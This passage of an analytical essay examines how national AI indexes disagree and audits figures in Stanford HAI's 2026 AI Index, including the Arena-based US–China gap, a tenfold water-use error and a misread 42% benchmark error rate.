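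| Global Index on Responsible AI | Rights and ethics | 138 | 25 | 32 | 6 | 5 |

Levy Yeyati gives the American rank on Stanford's tool as 17th, which must be an error, because he also gives the United States the top score and a spread of only four places across all seven indexes. His table has 191 countries in the IMF index, but his text has 174, the number in the Indian parliamentary question that put India 80th. He also reports a spread of 61 places for India, from 4th of 36 to 65th of 191. Those ranks put India in the top 11% of one list and the top 34% of the other, which is still a real difference but a less dramatic one.

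He also overstates what the averages mean when he compares some of the correlations to flipping a coin. Coin flips would produce a correlation near zero, and 0.47 is moderate. Because he used scores instead of ranks, one extreme country can have a large effect. The United States is far ahead on both Stanford's and Tortoise's scales, which probably accounts for part of the 0.88.

Low correlation among the seven indexes isn't necessarily a sign of error, because they aren't all meant to measure the same thing. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indexes of AI development and adoption from indexes of AI governance. The vibrancy ranking is in the first group and the Global Index on Responsible AI is in the second, so a country could deserve a high place on one and a low place on the other. This distinction can't explain the weak correlation between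 the Stanford and IMF indexes, which are both in the first group.

Size and income probably explain more of the difference between the two rankings. Levy Yeyati finds a correlation of 0.01 between income per person and Stanford's research and development scores, compared with 0.70 for the IMF's innovation scores. Stanford's scores mostly favor large countries, and the IMF's favor rich ones. India, which is large and poor, therefore ranks high on Stanford's list and low on the IMF's, while the reverse is true of Estonia, which is small and fairly rich.

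Where the indexes measure similar things, they often agree. Stanford's and Tortoise's research scores have a correlation of 0.86, and the scores of Oxford Insights and the IMF have correlations of 0.92 for infrastructure and 0.85 for governance and regulation. Levy Yeyati objects that measures of innovation have an average correlation of only 0.58 across six indexes, even though they cover the same subject. But that average includes pairs such as Stanford's counts of papers and models and the IMF's measure of innovation and economic integration, which have little in common beyond the general topic.

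Poor measurement explains some of the disagreement between indices better than a difference of purpose does. Stanford's education scores, which were based on counts of degree programmes taught in English, have a correlation of just 0.38 with Tortoise's talent scores and almost none with the IMF's scores for human capital.

Levy Yeyati is wrong to claim in a footnote that Stanford's tool covers no Latin American countries, which he calls evidence of bias. The tool's 36 countries include Mexico and Brazil, and his own regression table reports an effect of being in Latin America on the vibrancy score, which he couldn't have estimated without at least one country from the region. He could fairly have said that the tool leaves out most of Latin America.

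### Do governments "invest for the index"?

Levy Yeyati's most serious charge is that rankings change policy for the worse. He argues that because scores affect reputation and funding, governments "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies, chasing patents and opening showcase institutions instead of building what their citizens need. The incentive exists, since a national AI strategy counted for more than private investment in Stanford's November 2024 weights and is much cheaper to produce. But the examples he offers as evidence that governments respond to it vary greatly in quality.

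Levy Yeyati's best evidence comes from Saudi Arabia, whose data and AI strategy sets a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. The target shows that officials treat a rank as a goal in itself, but not that they moved money from something more useful, which the charge requires. He also says that the United Arab Emirates recruited foreign talent partly to climb innovation tables, but he cites no statement or budget that shows this motive, and a country that wants an AI industry would recruit the same people anyway.

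Levy Yeyati's European example is conjecture, and not very consistent. In his introduction, he says that perceived gaps in readiness partly motivated the EU's AI Act, but later he says that the EU's good scores on the IMF and AGILE indexes reinforced its ambition to regulate. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before either index existed. The American example has a similar problem, because the country's preference for venture capital is decades older than any AI ranking. He says himself that his evidence about Latin American governments publishing strategies in English to gain visibility is anecdotal. Brazil and Chile weaken his argument, because by his account they invested in ethics and rights although the rankings gave them little credit for it.

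*Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), the peer-reviewed version that the Inter-American Development Bank published in March, makes a milder claim. Its abstract says that flaws in the indexes "might incentivize" such behaviour, which is about as much as the examples can support. "Political distortions" no longer appears in the list of five structural problems.

South Korea comes closest to a documented case of distortion. Ha used the count of zero in 2024 to ask for public support, the government started its model project the following year, and the ministry now advertises each listing by Epoch AI. But Shin & Kim say the project is meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI, and a government with that aim would fund much the same models even if nobody counted them. It would be real evidence of distortion if the project's six-monthly evaluations gave teams credit for an Epoch AI listing, but the firm's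 account mentions no such rule.

India's ministers quoted the ranking that suited them and ignored the one that didn't, while South Korea's ministers asked the compiler to count again. These tactics cost almost nothing, so they are probably more common than investing to improve a ranking.

Levy Yeyati proposes to remove the temptation with an "adaptive" index, which the Inter-American Development Bank and two other regional institutions would pilot in Latin America. Every country would report on basics such as infrastructure and skills, then choose further modules to match its own priorities and set the weights with business and civil society. Each would track its own progress without a ranking, so governments would no longer gain by overtaking one another. But a ministry that already picks the more flattering of two rankings could also pick the more flattering modules.

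## How well the most quoted figures measure AI progress

One of the most repeated findings of the 2026 AI Index is that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead. Stanford HAI lists this second among the takeaways at the front of the report but doesn't name the test behind the percentage. The second chapter, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), explains that the 2.7% is a difference between two Arena scores.

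### What a lead of 2.7% means

Arena is a website where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale like the one for chess players. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model is d points ahead of another, the share of votes it should win, P, is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. A 39-point lead means that the American model should win about 56% of votes between the two, counting a tie as half a win. Stanford HAI instead divided the lead by the lower score:

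(1,503 − 1,464) ÷ 1,464 = 2.7%

This percentage has no fixed meaning because the rating scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the American model would still win 56% of votes, but its percentage lead would fall to 39 ÷ 2,464, or 1.6%. Likewise, 20°C is 33% more than 15°C, but the same two temperatures differ by 15% in Fahrenheit.

Stanford HAI doesn't calculate the percentage consistently. The chapter gives a 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. The first is a percentage of the higher score and the second is a percentage of the lower score. The chapter also describes the US–China gap as staying "in the single digits" over the past year, which could still be a large lead. A 9% gap would be about 130 points, enough for the leader to win 68% of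 votes.

Vote shares make the chapter's comparisons easier to judge:

| Comparison | Date | Lead in points | Stanford's percentage | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US over China | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| US over China | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Closed over open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open-weight | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
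| Closed over open-weight | March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |

The gap between closed and open-weight models and the gap between the United States and China followed almost the same path. Each shrank to a few points and then grew to 40 or 50. Yet in consecutive highlights, Stanford HAI writes that the first "reopened" and the second "effectively closed". A journalist who had only the US–China scores for February 2025 and March 2026 could fairly have written that the American lead had widened.

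HAI also contradicts itself on whether a Chinese model ever led. In the takeaways, it says the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In the chapter, it puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 5 points behind the best American model in February 2025, then says a page later that DeepSeek-R1 "matched and surpassed" the American models. On the report's web page, HAI describes the Arena chart as showing American models ahead throughout. A 5-point gap could easily be noise, and the chapter gives no margins of error, so the data support little more than the conclusion that the two countries were roughly level in February 2025.

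### Is the gap closed?

In one sense, the two models are close. In blind comparisons, people choose the Chinese model's answer 44% of the time, and most users would barely notice a difference that small.

The gap can also be expressed in time. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points is about five months of progress, though this estimate is rough because Arena's ratings shift as new models and voters arrive. In early 2026, Epoch AI combined results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale and found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A lag of five to seven months is compatible with a 56% vote share, but it gives a different impression from "effectively closed", particularly to a government deciding whether export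 controls on chips are working.

Arena may also understate how much models differ on hard problems. If two models both answer an easy question well, the vote between them is close to random, even if one is much better at difficult research or programming.

There is still a good case for using Arena. Visitors keep asking new questions, so developers can't simply train a model on a fixed list of answers. The ratings have no ceiling, whereas on an ordinary test the gap between two good models shrinks as both approach full marks. Arena has also rated models from both countries since 2023.

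Arena's main weakness is that companies can optimise for it. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argue that developers gain an advantage if they can test or swap variants of a model outside the public record. They also found that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. Nobody has shown whether this raises the scores of American or Chinese models more, so it makes the estimated gap between them less certain but doesn't justify raising or lowering it.

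### How the press used the figure

Some news outlets made the percentage more misleading by comparing it with figures from other tests. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in the share of test questions that models answered correctly, while the newer one is a ratio of Arena ratings, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much the gap narrowed.

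crypto.news' *Stanford 2026 AI Index* (2026) makes the same comparison but names the older tests: MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (coding). It puts the American lead on them at the end of 2024 at 0.3, 1.6 and 3.7 percentage points, respectively. The 2.7% figure does not come from any of these tests, so treating it as the next in the series would wrongly suggest that the lead had since grown on MMLU and MATH and shrunk on HumanEval.

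Both outlets are right about the broad direction, because the American lead was large in 2023 on these tests and on Arena. They also name Arena as the source of the 2.7% figure, which HAI doesn't do in its own takeaways.

### Six companies or four

Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI are within 25 Arena points of each other, with Anthropic on 1,503 and OpenAI on 1,481. A United Nations University web page wrongly includes Alibaba and DeepSeek in this group. DeepSeek has 1,424 points, 79 fewer than Anthropic.

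The chapter's web page, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), now lists "4 companies" within 25 points, followed by the scores of all six. UNU most likely copied the number six from an earlier version, although it could have misread the list. The correction also matters for the US–China comparison, because the original claim put two Chinese companies in the leading group, while all four companies in the corrected group are American.

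The list also leaves out ByteDance, the highest-rated Chinese developer at 1,464 points, ahead of Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### The water estimate

In April, Stanford HAI reported that a year of answering questions with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, may consume more water than 12 million people need to drink. The current report gives the figure as 1.2 million. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025), the source of the estimate, gave 1.2 million from the start, so Stanford introduced the tenfold error.

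"How Hungry is AI?" estimates that a short GPT-4o query uses 0.42 watt-hours of electricity and a medium one about 1.2. It assumes that 80% of queries are short and projects 772 billion queries in 2025, which gives between 391,509 and 463,269 megawatt-hours for the year. At about 3.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, those queries would use between 1.33 and 1.58 million kilolitres of water.

Stanford HAI's chart puts the drinking needs of 1.2 million people at 1,314,000 kilolitres a year, or 3 litres a day each. At that rate, GPT-4o's annual water use would supply between 1.22 and 1.44 million people. The April version of the chart labelled the same 1,314,000 kilolitres as enough for 12 million people. Dividing one number by the other would have exposed the mistake, because it gives each person only 0.3 litres a day, about one glass. The text beside the chart also gave GPT-4o's total as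 "1.3 to 1.6 kiloliters", which is too low by a factor of a million.

Even the correct figure is less certain than it looks. OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, so Jegham and colleagues inferred the hardware from the speed of the answers. The number of queries affects the estimate even more. They started from 700 million a day and assumed rapid growth, which tripled the yearly total compared with a constant rate. They made the projection in spring 2025, and that August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Stanford HAI nonetheless presented the projection in April 2026 as GPT-4o's annual use.

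About 92% of the water is used at power stations, not in data centres, and the estimate for that part uses a US national average. A data centre with an unusual electricity supply could have a very different water footprint.

HAI corrected the number without announcing it. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), HAI's summary of the report, gave 12 million in April. It now gives 1.2 million, but still has its original date of 13 April and no correction notice. Quartz's article still gave 12 million in July. HAI had made the change by August, but without a notice journalists had little reason to check again. South Korea's corrected model count did come with a new date for the data.

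HAI quietly changed another figure besides the one for water. In April the report put journals' share of AI publications in 2024 at 62.8%, and it now puts it at 47%, which matches the chart. Other discrepancies remain. The share of people using generative AI in the United Arab Emirates is 64% in the report and 54% in Lynch's summary. The best model's accuracy at reading analogue clocks is 50.1% in the report and 50.6% on the chapter's web page. None of these discrepancies would change anyone's view of AI, but they cast doubt on HAI's promise of "rigorously vetted" data.

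### The 42% error rate

Stanford HAI acknowledges several weaknesses in benchmarks. Models reach such high scores that a test can't distinguish between them, and some were trained on the test questions. Independent testers sometimes get lower scores than developers report. Many benchmarks come without measures of statistical significance, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a model is useful at work. Stanford HAI also reports that the share of invalid questions reaches 42% on GSM8K, a widely used test of school mathematics.

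That number is wrong. It comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a way to find invalid questions and did not measure how many there are. If a test measures a single ability, models that answer one question correctly should tend to answer the others correctly too. A question that breaks this pattern, for example because weak models do better on it than strong ones, may have a wrong answer key or confusing wording. For each of nine benchmarks, the researchers ranked the questions by how suspicious they looked, and reviewers then checked the top 50.

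On the benchmark with the most confirmed faults, the reviewers judged 42 of those 50 questions invalid, or 84%. Stanford HAI almost certainly mistook the count of 42 for a percentage. Other bars in its chart support this because they show odd percentages (9%, 23% and 31%), which are impossible in a sample of 50, where each question counts for 2%.

Correcting the missing factor of two would not be enough, because 84% would still describe only the 50 most suspicious questions, which don't represent the whole test. Truong and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the rate for GSM8K as a whole at about 5%. Their own analysis starts with 88 of 997 questions (9%) already labelled invalid, and their reviewer found 16 more.

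A broader definition of a faulty question can give a higher figure. A check of the first 100 GSM8K questions found problems with about 30, but nearly all of these were faults in the marking software, which rejected "$7.00" when the listed answer was "$7". Such faults are a serious problem for anyone using that software, but the questions themselves are mostly sound.

The Index's conclusion still holds after the correction, because a small share of bad questions can change a ranking when the best models all score near the top. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after an earlier team cleaned up the benchmark. It is still odd that the error got through, since Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's last-named author, is among the chapter's credited contributors, although that credit may cover advice on something else. HAI's web page for the chapter kept "error rates up to 42%" even after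 the number of companies within 25 points had changed to four.

### Whether the warnings reached readers

The summaries include few of these warnings. The warning that capability benchmarks may be unreliable appears in the report's introduction and the co-chairs' message, but not in any of its 15 top takeaways. Lynch mentions in one line that the ability to measure AI is lagging, then gives the 2.7% figure without a caveat.

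News headlines followed the report's takeaways. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) presents the closed gap without qualification. The headline of The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) mentions safety and public trust, but not doubts about the tests. A headline can't include every caveat, and in this case the omission kept the false 42% out of the headlines. HAI is more responsible, since it chose what to put on the report's first pages.

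The Decoder reported that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". Stanford HAI had rescaled the scores so that 100% is human performance, but most readers would take the figure to mean that AI now fixes nearly every bug in the test. The chapter's timeline of models lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 77% in September 2025 and GPT-5.1 at about 76% in November. HAI has since added the words "of meeting the human baseline" to the takeaway, which is clumsy but much better.

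The new starting point doesn't match the previous edition either. The White House economists took a score of 72% from the 2025 Index, whose data ran to the end of 2024. The 2026 edition puts the 2024 score at about 60% of the human level. Both figures could describe the same result only if humans scored about 120%, which is impossible, so the two editions must rely on different results for 2024. One possible reason is that OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model in December 2024 but didn't release the model until 2025.

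### What a yearly report misses

Even an accurate figure goes out of date quickly in this field. Stanford HAI reported in April 2026 that the best accuracy on OSWorld, a test of whether AI agents can carry out tasks on a computer, had risen from about 12% to 66.3% in a year, within 6 percentage points of human performance. At that pace, about 4.5 points a month, models would match humans in about six weeks.

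In February 2026, two months before the Index appeared, Anthropic reported a score of 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, just above the human baseline of 72.35%. Stanford HAI names the same model as the leader on Arena, so one chapter combines a new model's rating with an older model's record. The cut-off date for results varies from test to test. For Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Lynch compares 20% in 2025 with 77.3% "today".

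Anthropic has since released several stronger models, but 66.3% will remain the Index's latest figure until the next edition, probably in April 2027. The US–China comparison also goes out of date between editions. When a Chinese financial daily repeated the 2.7% lead in September 2026, the measurement was about six months old, longer than the five months of progress the lead represented.
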